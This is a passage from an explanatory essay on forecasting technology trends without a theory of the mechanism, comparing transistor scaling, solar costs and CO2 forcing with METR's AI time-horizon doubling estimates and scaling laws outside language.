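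The supply voltage could not keep falling. Even when a transistor is off, some electrons have enough thermal energy to leak through it. At room temperature, lowering its turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts can multiply this leakage by up to ten, and lowering it by 180 millivolts can multiply the leakage by up to a thousand. If the supply voltage stays fixed, halving a transistor's dimensions and doubling its speed leaves its power use unchanged, so the four transistors that now fit in the space of one give off four times as much heat.

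Dennard's team had pointed out in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour would not scale, but the rising trend in clock speeds did not show where the limit was. Farmer and Lafond reason similarly about electricity from coal. Fuel makes up about 40 percent of its cost, and power plants turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Raising that to two-thirds would only halve the fuel needed, while the cost of solar panels has halved every seven or eight years.

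AI developers know of some limits to scaling without a theory of the exponent. One is the supply of fresh text, which both Marcus and Amodei mention. But Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that models could also stop improving for a reason no one understands. He recalled that progress had sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical problems in training, then resumed after developers fixed them. A theory of scaling could help developers distinguish a real limit from a faulty training run, which they now have to do by trial and error.

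### Three doubling times for the same models

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the estimated time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model in its table.

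METR's estimate of how quickly the horizon doubles depends heavily on which models the fit includes. If the horizon doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(730/T) over two years (730 days). The last column applies this growth to Opus 4.5's horizon.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours |
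| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 302-fold | 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the three forecasts are less than two weeks, a little over six weeks and about 40 weeks. Much uncertainty remains even when the starting year is fixed. METR's 95 percent range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies between 23-fold and 113-fold growth. Its previous set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period, or 21-fold growth. The estimates for long tasks are also rough, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

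The data alone can't show which starting year is best. A longer record gives a better estimate if the rate has been constant, and a shorter one is better if the rate has changed. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records of technology costs gave smaller errors, at least up to 16 years, which would favour starting in 2019. But that finding applies only if the process stays the same, and the argument over AI is about whether the process sped up in 2024.

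Knowing the mechanism behind the fast pace could settle whether it will last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A developer that uses 1 percent of its compute for this training can raise the amount fiftyfold by moving compute from other uses, but after that the amount can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, the 89-day trend should not last, and a forecaster would have a reason to expect a slowdown that the fitted curve doesn't predict.

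That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Early signs in 2026 did not support the slow forecast. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that forecasts made a month earlier seemed much too conservative. This is a reason to doubt the 196-day trend, but it doesn't show how long the faster one will continue.

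### Forecasts for changed conditions

If CO2 starts to fall, a trend fitted to a century of rising temperatures is no help, but the logarithmic formula for forcing still applies. A drop from 425 to 350 parts per million would reduce the forcing by 5.35 · ln(425/350), or about 1.0 watt per square metre. The formula comes from the way CO2 absorbs infrared light, which doesn't depend on whether the concentration is rising or falling.

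AI developers face a similar change when they apply scaling to a field other than language. The investment firm Compound reviewed nearly 80 papers for *The Fickleness of Scaling Laws* and found that a tenfold increase in model size improves performance by 32 percent in language and image generation, but only by 15 percent in robotics, biology and models that simulate the physical world. Some biological sequence models with 15 to 100 billion parameters do worse than others with 30 to 100 million. Compound attributes this mainly to the data, because public collections of protein sequences contain many near-duplicates and little context. Performance measures are hard to compare across fields, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

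Developers could have discovered the difference without any theory, by training a few small models on protein data. A theory would be more useful if it predicted the result before they collected the data. Compound suggests that language scales well because its intrinsic dimension is low, at about 10. But Sharma and Kaplan's estimate for a small language model was at least 90, and in their theory a ninefold difference in dimension means a ninefold difference in the exponent. Because the estimates differ this much even for language, the best-studied case, no one can yet use the theory to forecast how models will scale in a new field.
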